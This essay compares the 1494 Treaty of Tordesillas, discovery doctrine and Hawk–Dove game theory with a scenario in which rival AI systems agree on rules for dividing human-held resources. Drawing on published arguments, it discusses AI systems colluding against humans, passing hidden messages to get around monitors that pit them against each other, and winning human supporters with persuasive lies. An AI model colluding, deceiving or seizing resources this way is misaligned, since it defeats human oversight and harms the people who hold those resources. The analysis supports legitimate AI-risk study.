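# Would Rival AI Systems Divide Resources by Rules That Leave Humans Out?

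## The division of 1493–94 and the question it raises about AI

In 1493 and 1494 the crowns of Castile and Portugal divided between themselves the lands across the Atlantic that their sailors had reached or might yet reach. Millions of people already lived there. Nobody consulted them, and almost none of them could have known about the negotiation. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect something similar to happen to humans in general. They think several powerful AI systems, each wary of the others, would agree on how to divide the land, energy and machines that people now own. Other writers think that rivalry among the systems, or the systems' own need for secure property, would protect people. How far the comparison holds depends on what the two crowns did and why.

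### From Alcáçovas to Tordesillas

Portugal and Castile first quarreled over the Canary Islands and Guinea, the stretch of West African coast from which Portuguese merchants brought back gold and slaves. In 1455 Pope Nicholas V gave Portugal the sole right to trade and conquer in Guinea, but Castile kept claiming it. From 1475 to 1479 the two kingdoms fought over the Castilian throne. Castile did better on land and Portugal at sea, where in 1478 a Portuguese squadron caught a fleet of thirty-five Castilian ships and took most of them to Lisbon.

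Castile and Portugal made peace at Alcáçovas, in southern Portugal, on 4 September 1479. Castile kept the Canaries, including islands it had not yet conquered. Portugal kept Guinea and its gold, the Azores, Madeira and the Cape Verde Islands, along with anything anyone later found from the Canaries down towards Guinea. Castile also promised to leave the conquest of Fez, a Muslim kingdom in Morocco, to the Portuguese. Whichever side broke the peace would owe 300,000 gold coins to the other. The following spring the Portuguese king, Afonso V, ordered his captains to seize any foreign ship they met in the reserved waters and throw its crew into the sea. In June 1481 Pope Sixtus IV copied the article on Guinea into a bull (a formal papal decree) called *Aeterni regis* and backed it with the Church's penalties.

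This settlement lasted until Christopher Columbus came home. He had sailed for Isabella of Castile and her husband, Ferdinand of Aragon, but in March 1493 storms drove him into the river at Lisbon, so Afonso's son and successor, John II, heard about the new islands from him before he got back to Spain. John claimed the islands under the treaty of 1479. Columbus replied that he had never seen the treaty and knew only that he had been ordered to stay away from Guinea. Both men had a point, because the treaty was loosely worded. The Portuguese took it to cover everything south of the Canaries, which would include the Caribbean, while the Castilians took it to cover the African side of the ocean. John began fitting out a fleet to take possession of the islands.

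Ferdinand and Isabella turned to the new pope, Alexander VI, a native of Valencia and a friend of Ferdinand. He issued four bulls for them in 1493. In the first, *Inter caetera*, dated 3 May, he gave Castile the lands its envoys had found, provided that no Christian ruler already owned them, and left Portugal's earlier rights intact. A companion bull, *Eximiae devotionis*, gave Castile the same privileges in its new lands that Portugal enjoyed in Africa. In the third, dated 4 May and also titled *Inter caetera*, Alexander dropped the general safeguard for Portugal and drew a line from pole to pole, 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands. Everything beyond the line went to Castile, except land that a Christian ruler had held by Christmas 1492. Anyone who crossed it to trade without Castile's licence, even a king or emperor, faced excommunication. The fourth bull, *Dudum siquidem*,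 issued in September, extended the grant to any land Castilian ships might reach by sailing west or south, even if it belonged to India, and cancelled Portugal's older grants wherever the Portuguese had not yet taken possession.

John had the stronger navy, and bases in the Azores and Madeira near the route Castilian ships took home, so he negotiated directly with Ferdinand and Isabella instead of competing with Ferdinand for the pope's support. An early Portuguese proposal was an east–west line through the Canaries, with the ocean south of it reserved for Portugal. In the end the two sides kept the pope's north–south line but moved it to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, roughly halfway to the islands Columbus had found. Their representatives signed the Treaty of Tordesillas on 7 June 1494.

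Land that Portuguese ships found east of the line would belong to Portugal, and land that Castilian ships found west of it to Castile. Neither crown was to send ships to the other's side to explore, trade or conquer. If a ship found land on the wrong side by accident, its crown had to hand the land over at once. Castilian ships had to cross the Portuguese zone to reach their own, so they got free passage if they sailed straight through. Castile could also keep any land its ships had found by 20 June of that year in the last 120 leagues on Portugal's side of the line, even if the news arrived later. To fix the boundary, each crown was to send one or two ships within ten months, carrying equal numbers of pilots and astrologers, some of whom would travel aboard the other side's ships.

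Each crown got something it wanted and avoided a war. Portugal secured the African coast and the sea route to India, which its sailors had partly opened by reaching the southern tip of Africa in 1488. Its side of the line also turned out to include eastern Brazil, where Pedro Álvares Cabral landed in 1500. Portugal, the stronger naval power, left Castile free to act in most of the Americas, where little wealth had yet been found, and promised Castilian ships safe passage.

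The joint survey never sailed. The negotiators had not settled which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from or how long a league was, and over the next few decades experts put the line anywhere from about 42 to about 50 degrees west, a spread of about 800 kilometres at the equator. The two crowns still mostly kept to the division. When they disputed the Moluccas, the Asian islands where cloves grew, they drew a second line on the far side of the globe in 1529, and Portugal paid 350,000 ducats for Castile's claim. But Portuguese settlers in Brazil spread west across the first line without much Spanish resistance, and from 1565 Spain colonised the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side of the Asian line. The crowns did not formally abandon the 1494 division until 1750, though a single king ruled both countries for sixty of those years.

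### Who was absent

In the bull of 4 May, Alexander described the inhabitants as numerous, peaceful and likely to make good Christians, and he told Ferdinand and Isabella to send them teachers. But he did not treat their living there as a reason why the land might not be his to give. Only possession by a Christian ruler counted against the grant. The treaty signed at Tordesillas left the inhabitants out altogether, and its clauses concern ships, leagues and the two crowns. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the negotiators took no account of local peoples or of the borders between them.

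The peoples of the Americas never acknowledged the line. It is hard to see what respecting it would have meant for them, since it settled only which Europeans might come. Soldiers and settlers later conquered them place by place, and the agreement helped by removing the worry that the other crown would interfere.

Canary Islanders had benefited from that interference during the war of 1475–79, when Portuguese forces helped them against the Castilians. Portugal lost its reason to help when it conceded the islands to Castile in the Treaty of Alcáçovas.

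The other European crowns were absent too, but they had ships with which to challenge the division. Francis I of France asked to see the clause in Adam's will that shut him out of a share in the world. French captains raided Spanish and Portuguese shipping so heavily that in 1559 French and Spanish negotiators reached an unwritten understanding. West of a certain meridian and south of the Tropic of Cancer, Frenchmen would sail at their own risk, and violence there would not breach the peace in Europe. English privateers followed, then the Dutch. In 1604 the English and the Spanish signed a peace treaty whose article on the Indies was so vague that the English read it as letting them in and the Spanish as keeping them out. In 1648, in its treaty with the Dutch, Spain for the first time openly recognised another nation's right to trade and hold territory in both the East and West Indies. The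 newcomers then began claiming exclusive zones of their own.

### Voice, standing and share

Two terms help apply this case to AI. A party's *holdings* are what it controls and uses, such as land, energy, machines, money and legal claims. The people of the Caribbean therefore had holdings in 1493, whatever European lawyers thought of their title. A *third party* is one whose holdings others divide under an agreement it has no part in. The inhabitants of the Americas were third parties. France was not, because Castile and Portugal were not dividing anything French. It was a rival they had left out, and it took a share by force.

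An *allocation convention* is a rule about who gets what that each rival follows because it expects the others to follow it. Tordesillas was a written treaty, with oaths, penalties and a request that the pope censure whoever broke it, but no higher authority could have forced either crown to comply. The treaty must have held in large part because each crown expected the other to stay away as long as it did so itself. Rivals can follow such a convention without writing it down or ever meeting.

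*Omission* means being left out of a division, and it comes in three degrees. A party has *no voice* if those who make the division do not consult it. It has *no standing* if the rule they adopt does not recognise its claims. It has *no share* if it keeps nothing.

The degrees do not always occur together. Suppose a Christian prince had held an island west of Alexander's line at Christmas 1492. Nobody would have consulted him, but the bull's exception would have let him keep the island, so he would have had standing and a share without a voice. Fez had neither voice nor standing. In 1479 Castile and Portugal settled between themselves who might conquer it, without asking its ruler or treating his rule as an obstacle. It kept most of its territory anyway, because the Portuguese took towns on the coast but never managed to take the kingdom. The Taíno of Hispaniola, the island where Columbus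 left his first garrison, ended up with no voice, standing or share. Within two generations, conquest, forced labour and disease had killed most of them and destroyed their hold on the land.

Of the three, a share matters most in the short run, but it is insecure without standing. Fez kept its land because Portugal was too weak to take it, and the agreement of 1479 would not have protected Fez from a stronger Portugal.

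The same distinctions apply to an imagined division among AI systems. Suppose several of them split up a continent's power stations. They might set aside a fixed supply for human households without asking anyone. People would then have standing and a share, but no voice. Or the systems might agree on a rule that ignores households, while each keeps supplying them because cutting them off is not worth the trouble. People would then have a share but no standing, and the supply would last only as long as cutting it off was not worth the trouble. Or the systems might use all the power themselves.

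### The question for AI

If several AI systems of comparable strength had conflicting aims and wanted things that humans hold, would they settle on a convention for dividing resources that leaves humans out, and to what degree?

Each part of that description matters. If one system were far stronger than the rest, it would have little need to agree on a division. Castile and Portugal bargained because one was stronger on land and the other at sea, and neither could easily take everything. If the systems all wanted the same outcome, they would have nothing to divide. And if they had no use for what humans own, they could divide resources without touching human property. The condition that they do have a use for it is probably the easiest to imagine being met, since a system pursuing almost any large aim would need electricity, computer chips and somewhere to put them, and people own nearly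 all of these.

In late 2026, the strongest AI systems belong to competing companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and act on instructions from those companies and their customers. The systems cannot legally own anything, so the machines they run on and the money they spend belong to some person or organisation. The rivalry is mainly between firms and between governments. If two of these companies used their systems to divide a market between them in a way that harmed the public, that would be a familiar kind of division, made by people with the help of software. The case would resemble 1493 only if the systems themselves were the rivals, with aims that were not simply those of whoever was instructing them and enough control over resources to act on those aims.

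Even then, humans' position would differ from that of the Taíno in three ways that might matter. First, humans make AI systems and try to shape their goals in the process, whereas the Taíno had no part in shaping the goals of Ferdinand or John. Second, humans are the systems' *principals*, meaning the ones who give the instructions, and each system is an *agent*, which acts on a principal's behalf. A rival AI system might therefore be negotiating for some of the people whose property was under discussion. Third, humans control the data centres, power lines and chip factories that AI systems need, while the Taíno did not control the shipyards of Lisbon and Seville.

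## The argument that humans would be left out

The economist Robin Hanson once compared living among machines far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they want a place whose laws will protect their savings. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on what they already owned if AI systems kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they applied to humans. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 forum post, quotes the passage and objects that systems that could merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace. The argument in this section also replies to Hanson, but it works even if the systems stay separate and keep competing.

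### Three versions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, made this argument in a comment under that post in about 2019. His first examples were a tiger that attacks a child and cannot understand why the whole band of hunter-gatherers turns on it, and hunter-gatherers who plunder a village and find an army coming after them. His third was the Europeans, who fought each other constantly but still divided much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagined a prophet in a Native American tribe who urged people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power. He wrote that the prophet would have been disastrously wrong and that he expected something similar for humans, even if the AI systems had different designs and owners and were ordered to compete.

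About three years later he defended the comparison in the comments on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*. A sceptic there, apparently Hanson himself, could believe that AI systems would become powerful but saw no reason for them to band together against people. The sceptic wrote that humans got the better of horses, but that horses had not built humans or put each human to work for a particular horse.

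Kokotajlo answered with an invented island, Atlantis, ringed by cliffs so that nobody can land without permission. Its people have the technology of ancient Greece, and their laws forbid them to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas. They are allowed to fire a gun but not to know how it works. From 1500 they trade with Europeans, buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo found it very hard to believe that the islanders would still be in charge. He granted that humans would start out as the owners and employers, but doubted that this would protect them for long. His argument relies heavily on the ban on learning, which represents his assumption that people could never keep up with AI research. He noted that colonised peoples, by contrast, could at least in principle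 learn their conquerors' methods and catch up.

The second version is a 2023 essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and "mutually misaligned" means that the systems' aims conflict with each other's as well as with ours. The essay criticises the plan to keep such systems under control by setting them against each other, for instance by having one supervise another. It mentions some exotic ways the systems might conspire anyway, such as hiding messages in ordinary text, or reasoning so alike that they could predict each other without communicating. But it argues that they could conspire without these methods, simply because they could talk to each other more easily than to humans, just as rival colonisers could talk to each other more easily than to their victims.

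Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the third, a web page titled *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless they have negotiated a trade. That agreement does not oblige the AIs to treat most of the Earth as human property if humans pose little threat. Yudkowsky and Soares also think robbing humans would not make either AI look like a thief to the other, just as a farmer does not look like a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

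Yudkowsky and Soares then describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board marked with options. The law requires the human residents to obey. They predict that the humans would come to hold almost all the power, because the arrangement is so far from any stable balance, but do not claim to know when or how it would end.

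Yudkowsky had already stated the conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, a list, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal. He wrote that if twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) existed alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with us.

These writers assume different gaps in ability between AI systems and humans. Mice cannot read contracts, so we can learn little from the city of mice about systems only somewhat cleverer than people. Kokotajlo made the bolder claim that even systems no better than humans at coordinating would, more likely than not, join a coup once they had a high chance of success.

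### Negotiating faster and more often

Of the three, only *A Common-Sense Case* explains in any detail how bitter rivals would end up on the same side of a bargain. Powerful parties can go through many rounds of offers, improving them each time, while a weaker party waits for its next meeting. Each round gives them another chance to protect their interests, so the terms gradually come to favour them over whoever is absent.

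The paper illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe that two industrial nations have come to colonise. The nations hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe proposes a deal to one of them. The tribe will guide that nation to the territory's resources and help it trap the other, in return for protection and a share of the prosperity. The offer is sensible, and the nation considers it in good faith. But before it next meets the tribe, it meets its enemy several times. At one of these meetings, its diplomats gain an advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy becomes more suspicious, which makes the trap harder to set and the tribe's offer less valuable. After a few more hints, everybody knows about the scheme. The enemy then makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not have matched, and the two nations reach a settlement that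 leaves the tribe worse off.

The story is plausible, but the tribe is weak as well as slow, and its weakness may matter more. France was also left out of the negotiations at Tordesillas, but it had ships and later took a share. Being slow to negotiate hurts a party most when its only asset is its ability to tip the balance between two stronger ones, because it has to bargain with that asset before the other two reach an agreement.

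Some experimental evidence supports the idea that channels of communication matter. In a laboratory study of three-person negotiations, *How communication links influence coalition bargaining* (2003), limiting who could talk to whom strongly changed the results, though not always as theory predicted. The findings suggested that a party with poor alternatives gains from restricted channels, especially if the others have to communicate through it. Humans build and run the channels between AI systems, so for now they may be able to make the systems communicate through them. The systems could get around this by sending hidden messages, for example. Another possible difficulty, which *Cooperation With and Between AGIs* (2022) suggests as a guess, is that AI systems will exchange pieces of their internal representations instead of words.

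Speed alone is a less certain advantage. In Abhinay Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), the side that loses less by waiting gets the better price. Suppose a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. If both are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000, but a seller in no hurry might get £69,000 from a desperate buyer. An AI system that could do a great deal with a power station in one day would lose more from a day's delay than a slower owner would. It might therefore pay more to close the deal, as long as the owner could keep the power station until then.

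Evidence from eBay is mixed on whether delay helps a bargainer. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* reports that buyers and sellers there behave much as predicted by an old theory in which delay signals bargaining power. But slow sellers also lost business. For goods under $30, when a seller took twice as long as usual to make a counter-offer, the buyer was 9 per cent less likely to reply with another.

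One reader of *A Common-Sense Case* objected on engineering grounds that companies need not build systems that have time to scheme. A program can receive a request without context, answer it and forget it. It might check an intensive-care patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, a building's structure, with no memory of the patient and no spare computing time to conspire. The reader did not think this approach was foolproof, and it would not cover AI agents that work in groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) points out that negotiating agents have to find partners and that research teams of agents have to form around problems.

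### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but all of them rely on something like this:

1. Several AI systems want what humans hold.
2. Fighting over it is costly, so the systems gain from a rule for dividing it.
3. A rule needs the consent only of those who could upset it.
4. Humans could not upset it, and they add little to what the systems could do without them.
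5. No AI system cares enough about humans to pay for their share.

If all five claims are true, the systems have a reason to adopt an allocation convention that leaves humans out and no reason to change it for humans' sake. The claims about what rivals lose by fighting and about whose consent counts generalise from observations of human rivals. The other three are forecasts about what AI systems will want, how weak humans will be compared with them, and how little the systems will care about humans.

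The argument forecasts that several AI systems will want what people own, but Yudkowsky and Soares are themselves unsure that there will be several. One system might get so far ahead that it dominates the rest, or a group of them might merge. Kokotajlo adds that systems trained in similar ways might share the same values and never split into factions. Humans would be no safer then, since a single system could take what it wanted. If there were several systems but none had a use for what people own, people would keep it, at least until a system found a use for it.

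The claim that rivals gain from a rule is better supported. Two systems that both want a power station, and would wreck it by fighting, have a common interest in some agreement, whatever they think of each other. They could still fail to reach one. Muthoo attributes many wars and strikes to negotiators who commit in advance to incompatible positions, or who lack information the other side has. A critic of *A Common-Sense Case* argued that colonisation was mostly a race, with very little cooperation between the colonisers, and that native peoples picked sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the critic thought their choice of allies was probably part of the reason. The critic conceded that colonised peoples did not generally end up better off.

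If AI systems failed to agree, humans might benefit as allies, as the Canary Islanders did while Castile and Portugal were at war. But humans might also be a hindrance. Kokotajlo observes that a system at war would have an advantage if it did not have to avoid harming human bystanders.

When no court or police force stands above the parties, a rule almost by definition needs the consent only of those who could upset it. Someone who can neither punish the rivals for following a rule nor reward them for changing it gives them no reason to change it. Human law does protect some creatures that can do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares mention pets and ecosystems, and attribute their limited protection to human values and taste. AI systems might likewise keep to rules that protected powerless people, out of concern for them or because training had made the systems law-abiding. Researchers have hardly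 begun to test this on AI. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, most studies of language models in strategic games have two players, so they can't test whether some players would leave out another.

The claim about human weakness is false today, since people own the data centres and can switch them off. It combines two claims, that humans could not seriously harm the AI systems and that humans would not seriously benefit them. If either were false, humans would have something to bargain with. Kokotajlo expects both to become true with time. He thinks AI factions would want human supporters at first, but would soon find that persuasive lies won them more support than honest promises. Eventually, he expects, human supporters would be more of a liability than an asset to their own faction.

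*A Common-Sense Case* assumes that none of the systems cares about humans for their own sake. A reader replied that this was quite unlikely, and that systems with some concern for humans would probably band together. A single such system might be enough. If it were strong enough to block a deal, it could give people part of its own share, and the others would have no reason to object because they would lose nothing. How much people got would depend on how much that system cared about them compared with its other goals.

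Since the argument needs all five premises, modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. The remaining 67 per cent would include cases where humans lose their property in other ways, for example to a single dominant system, so their chance of keeping it would be lower than that.

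Even if every premise holds, it is not obvious how much humans would lose. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two AIs need not assign *most* of the Earth's resources to humans, and they expect the mice to end up with "little or no" real power. Both statements are compatible with humans keeping a small share. The argument is strongest on whether humans would have a say or a recognized claim, because the AIs would have no reason to consult people who could not affect the outcome, or to write their claims into the rule. Humans would end up with no share only if the last of their holdings were also worth the AIs' effort to take.

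### Alliance and extinction

One of two stronger claims often made alongside this argument is that the AI systems would form a single alliance against humanity. *A Common-Sense Case* has "allying" in its title, and Kokotajlo has written of AI systems ganging up on humans. He argues that other coalitions would not last. For example, all the systems but one might join with humans to defeat the remaining system, but the winners would then have to choose whom to drop next, while humans kept growing weaker.

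Rivals can agree on a division without uniting, as Castile and Portugal did. In his original comment, Kokotajlo thought that AI systems might be fighting each other furiously and still cut humans out of whatever deal they reached. Someone who doubts that AI systems would ever unite can therefore still accept the whole argument.

The other claim is that the systems would kill everyone. Kokotajlo expected them to dispose of humans once the AI factions had settled their conflict. That would follow only if people were enough of a threat to be worth killing, or if the systems wanted the things people need to stay alive. The forum essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* questions the common assumption that such systems would subjugate or eradicate humanity, and uses evolutionary biology and game theory to look for other ways powerful agents come to coexist. But the agents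 in its examples all have power, and humans would have little if the argument in this section is right.

People could also die without any AI system intending it. If several systems divided all of a continent's electricity among themselves, its water pumps and hospitals would stop working.

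## How rivals settle on a rule for dividing what others hold

Rivals can settle on the same rule for dividing resources without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained one way this happens in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People who cannot communicate often choose the same thing because it stands out to all of them, and Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately name the same number from 1 to 100. Random guesses would match one time in a hundred. But as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), people tend to name 1, 50 or 100, so they match much more often.

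Focal points also help people with conflicting interests. Two armies disputing a plain may both stop at a river, because each can expect the other to stop there. A line through an open field gives neither side much reason to expect that. The pope's line may have been a focal point for Castile and Portugal, since they moved it instead of drawing a different kind of line.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that people keep to a rule because, as long as each expects the others to follow it, each does better by following it too. For example, two people rowing a boat adjust to each other until they share a rhythm, and then neither gains by changing pace alone. Another rhythm would have worked too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of convention include this possibility that people could have settled on something else.

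*Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) applies the idea to property. In a Yorkshire fishing village, an unwritten rule let whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after a storm take the driftwood there. Sugden also observes that British drivers who readily break the laws on seat belts and drinking still usually keep left, presumably to avoid oncoming traffic. It is less obvious why a latecomer to the beach would leave the wood, since every villager would like it for himself, while drivers hardly care which side they all use.

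### Fighting over a prize

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised the Hawk–Dove game in 1973 to study why animals so often settle contests without serious injury. Two contestants want the same thing. Each either fights for it or backs down if the other fights. Suppose that the prize is worth 10 and a fight costs 30 in all, that the contestants are equally strong, and that they split the prize if neither fights. On average they then receive:

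| | B fights | B backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | A −10, B −10 | A 10, B 0 |
| **A backs down** | A 0, B 10 | A 5, B 5 |

A would do better to back down if B always fought, and to fight if B always backed down. When nothing distinguishes the contestants, the stable outcome is for each to fight some of the time. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy*, a 2021 paper on the game, gives the probability of fighting as the value of the prize divided by the cost of a fight. Here that is 10/30, or one third, so both contestants fight in one contest out of nine. Fighting then yields an average of (1/3 × −10) + (2/3 × 10) = 3.33, and backing down yields (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 5) = 3.33, so neither contestant can gain by fighting more or less often.

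The rivals could instead follow a rule that whoever finds the prize first is ready to fight for it and the other backs down. If each is first half the time, each averages 5 and they never fight. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, since a latecomer who fought would get −10 instead of 0, and a first finder who backed down would get 5 instead of 10. The first finder doesn't have to be stronger or more deserving for this to hold. If the rule gave the prize to the latecomer, neither would gain by breaking it alone either.

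Maynard Smith used a rule of this kind to explain how males of one swallowtail butterfly species compete for hilltops, where they wait for females. Intruders usually leave after a brief contest. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, recounts how the biologist Larry Gilbert tested whether intruders left because the occupant was stronger or because it already held the hilltop. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its days off, so that each behaved as the sole owner. When he released them together, they fought for many minutes and badly injured each other. He never published the work because a virus killed his butterflies before he finished, but another researcher described similar behaviour in a closely related species.

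Even among the contestants, the rule works only if fighting costs more than the prize is worth. For a prize of 40, two fighters would average 5 each, so a latecomer would do better to fight than to leave with nothing. A contestant who came first in only a fifth of contests would average 2 under the rule, less than the 3.33 it would get with no rule, but it still could not gain by breaking the rule on its own. In Yee's model, the rule is stable as long as contestants have some chance, however small, of being the owner.

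### The occupant's loss

Suppose two AI systems are competing for a power station that a town already runs and that is worth 20 to the town. If the town cannot resist, every number in the table stays the same. The systems gain 10 between them and the town loses 20, but neither system's payoff includes the town's loss, however large it is.

So the finders' rule, "the first finder among us keeps it", is stable. If one system expects the other to take the station, holding back only lets the other have it.

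A holders' rule, "whoever now holds it keeps it, humans included", can also be stable, even if the town is helpless. Suppose the two systems also compete for things no human holds, and average 5 per contest because they defer to whoever came first. Each expects that if either robs a human, they will stop deferring and go back to fighting a third of the time, which would lower their average to 3.33. A system that took the station would gain 10 once but lose 1.67 in every later contest, so the gain would be gone after six contests. A system that expected many more contests than that would leave the station alone.

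The systems could therefore settle on either rule, but they would gain more from the finders' rule, because it gives them human property to share out. The threat behind the holders' rule is also not fully credible. After a breach, both systems would be better off forgiving it than fighting, and a system that foresaw this might risk the theft.

The holders' rule is the stronger candidate for a focal point. Land registers and contracts already record who holds what, and any system that had learned from human writing would know about them and expect its rivals to know too. The systems would not have to work out which of them had reached a power station first. This advantage is probably greatest before anyone has taken anything, and it might disappear after a few profitable thefts.

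### When a rival leaves a holding alone

The reasons a rival might have for sparing a human holding fit into one condition. It is a piece of bookkeeping, not a published model. A rival leaves the holding alone when

V < k + q + t + w

All five terms are in the same units, and each is the rival's own estimate:

- *V* is what the rival gains by taking the holding.
- *k* is the cost of human resistance, such as sabotage or switching machines off.
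- *q* is the loss of security for the rival's own property, if others become readier to take it.
- *t* is the trade with humans that the rival forgoes.
- *w* is the weight it gives to human interests or instructions, expressed as the gain it would give up to respect them.

In the power station example, let V be 10. Suppose taking the station would expose the system to 2 units of damage from the town's engineers, make its own property less safe by 1, and end the town's supply of spare parts worth 3 to the system. These add up to 6, so a system that cared nothing for the town would take the station and gain 4 overall. But the town would lose 20. If the system counted each unit of human loss as a quarter of a unit of its own, w would be 5, the total would be 11, and it would leave the station alone. Any weight above a fifth would be enough. The other terms measure what humans or other rivals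 can do to or for the system, so a bigger loss to the town directly raises the total only through w.

The condition applies to each holding separately, so people might lose their power stations but keep their houses. It must also be met for every rival within reach. If one system spared a power station out of concern for the town but did not defend the station, another system could still take it.

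An agreement between the rivals can raise V. Suppose any system that goes in bears the costs of 6, whether or not it ends up with the station. Without a rule, a system that expected its rival to go in too could count on only 3.33, so it would do better to stay out. Under the finders' rule, whichever system came first could count on the full 10 and would go in, so the rule would make the town less safe.

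### The discovery rule and the whalers

European powers followed something close to the finders' rule in the Americas. Chief Justice John Marshall described it in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, an 1823 U.S. Supreme Court case over land that chiefs of the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations had sold to private buyers in 1773 and 1775. According to the agreed facts, those nations had owned the land absolutely and received payment worth about $24,000 for the first sale and $31,000 for the second. The side that claimed the land under a grant from the United States won.

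Marshall explained that the European powers were all after nearly the same thing. To avoid conflicting settlements and war, they needed a principle to regulate acquisition "as between themselves". Under that principle, discovery gave the discoverer's government title against all other European governments, and it could complete that title by taking possession. No other power could interfere in how that government then treated the inhabitants.

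Under this discovery rule, Marshall recognised the inhabitants as the rightful occupants, with a legal claim to stay on their land and use it as they saw fit. But they lacked full title. They could lawfully sell only to the discoverer, and a European crown could grant their land to someone else while they were still living on it. The discoverer alone had the right to end their occupancy, by purchase or conquest. In the terms used for 1493, they had no voice in the rule, partial standing under it, and a share that lasted until the discoverer bought or took it.

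*Property and Empire* (Purdy, 2007) connects this result to a distinction in imperial law between the rules governing relations among "civilized" nations and those governing their dealings with peoples they considered "imperfect sovereigns". Marshall was uneasy about the result and conceded that treating the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest might seem extravagant. But he held that the courts could not question the principle, because a country had been settled under it and most people's property there depended on it.

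Marshall was writing more than three centuries after Columbus, for a country whose land titles rested on the rule, so his opinion is better evidence of what the rule had become than of what anyone intended in the 1490s. His account also shows how poorly the rule kept the peace. In two disputes, each side thought it had been there first, as Gilbert's butterflies did. The English and the Dutch both accepted that discovery gave title, but each claimed to have discovered the same stretch of North America, and they settled the matter by force. Britain and France later fought a long war over the country around the Ohio, which both claimed under the same principle.

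The inhabitants did best where they were dangerous. In 1763 the British king forbade his subjects to buy or settle land beyond the rivers that flow into the Atlantic. According to Marshall, the peoples there were powerful and brave enough to be feared, so the Crown wanted to calm their alarm about their property. The danger they posed corresponds to a large k in the condition above.

Whalers also made their own rules, with no state to impose them. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, used the rules that crews on the high seas followed for deciding who owned a whale to argue that property rights need not come from governments. Under one rule, a whale belonged to the boat whose line was fastened to it, but any crew could take it if it broke loose. Under another, used for faster and more dangerous whales, the first crew to land a harpoon kept its claim as long as it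 stayed in pursuit. Ellickson hypothesized that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that make their members as well off as possible overall.

The historian Robert Deal agrees that the whalers avoided violence and lawsuits, but argues in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011) that they did so without widely agreed norms. He says captains often had a poor grasp of the supposed rules and relied on negotiation and a sense of honourable conduct. If Deal is right, rivals may depend less on a shared rule than the Hawk–Dove game suggests, provided they expect to meet again and want to get back to work.

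On either account, the whalers' arrangements settled who got a whale but did little to limit how many they killed. American crews reached the Bering Strait in 1848 and drastically reduced the number of bowhead whales, which Iñupiat and Yupik communities hunted for food. Those communities had no part in the arrangements and could not stop the crews, who had much less reason to leave whales for them than to avoid quarrels with one another.

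### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can form conventions that nobody gave them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. A program paired agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of only its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, and groups of up to 200 agents did too.

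Some letters won more often than others, even when agents with no memory of earlier play showed no preference between them. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have revealed which convention a group would adopt. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that the result also depends on group size, in ways that differ between models.

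The researchers then planted agents that always chose a different letter from the established one. Depending on the model and the letters, the share of such agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of conventions where 3 per cent of agents could move a group from one to the other, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent. A minority too small to impose its convention directly could sometimes succeed by first moving the group to an intermediate one, though fewer than a tenth of these indirect routes reduced the total effort.

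A committed minority's influence depends on its position in the network as well as its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using choice probabilities taken from four language models. In a network of 10,000 where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the minority needed to sway the rest was typically 3 per cent if it held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if placed at random and 35 per cent if it held the worst-connected ones. A few well-placed agents committed to respecting human property might therefore protect it, and a few committed to ignoring it might do the reverse. But the options in these games are equally rewarding, whereas a minority defending the holders' rule would be asking the others to give something up, and would probably have to be larger.

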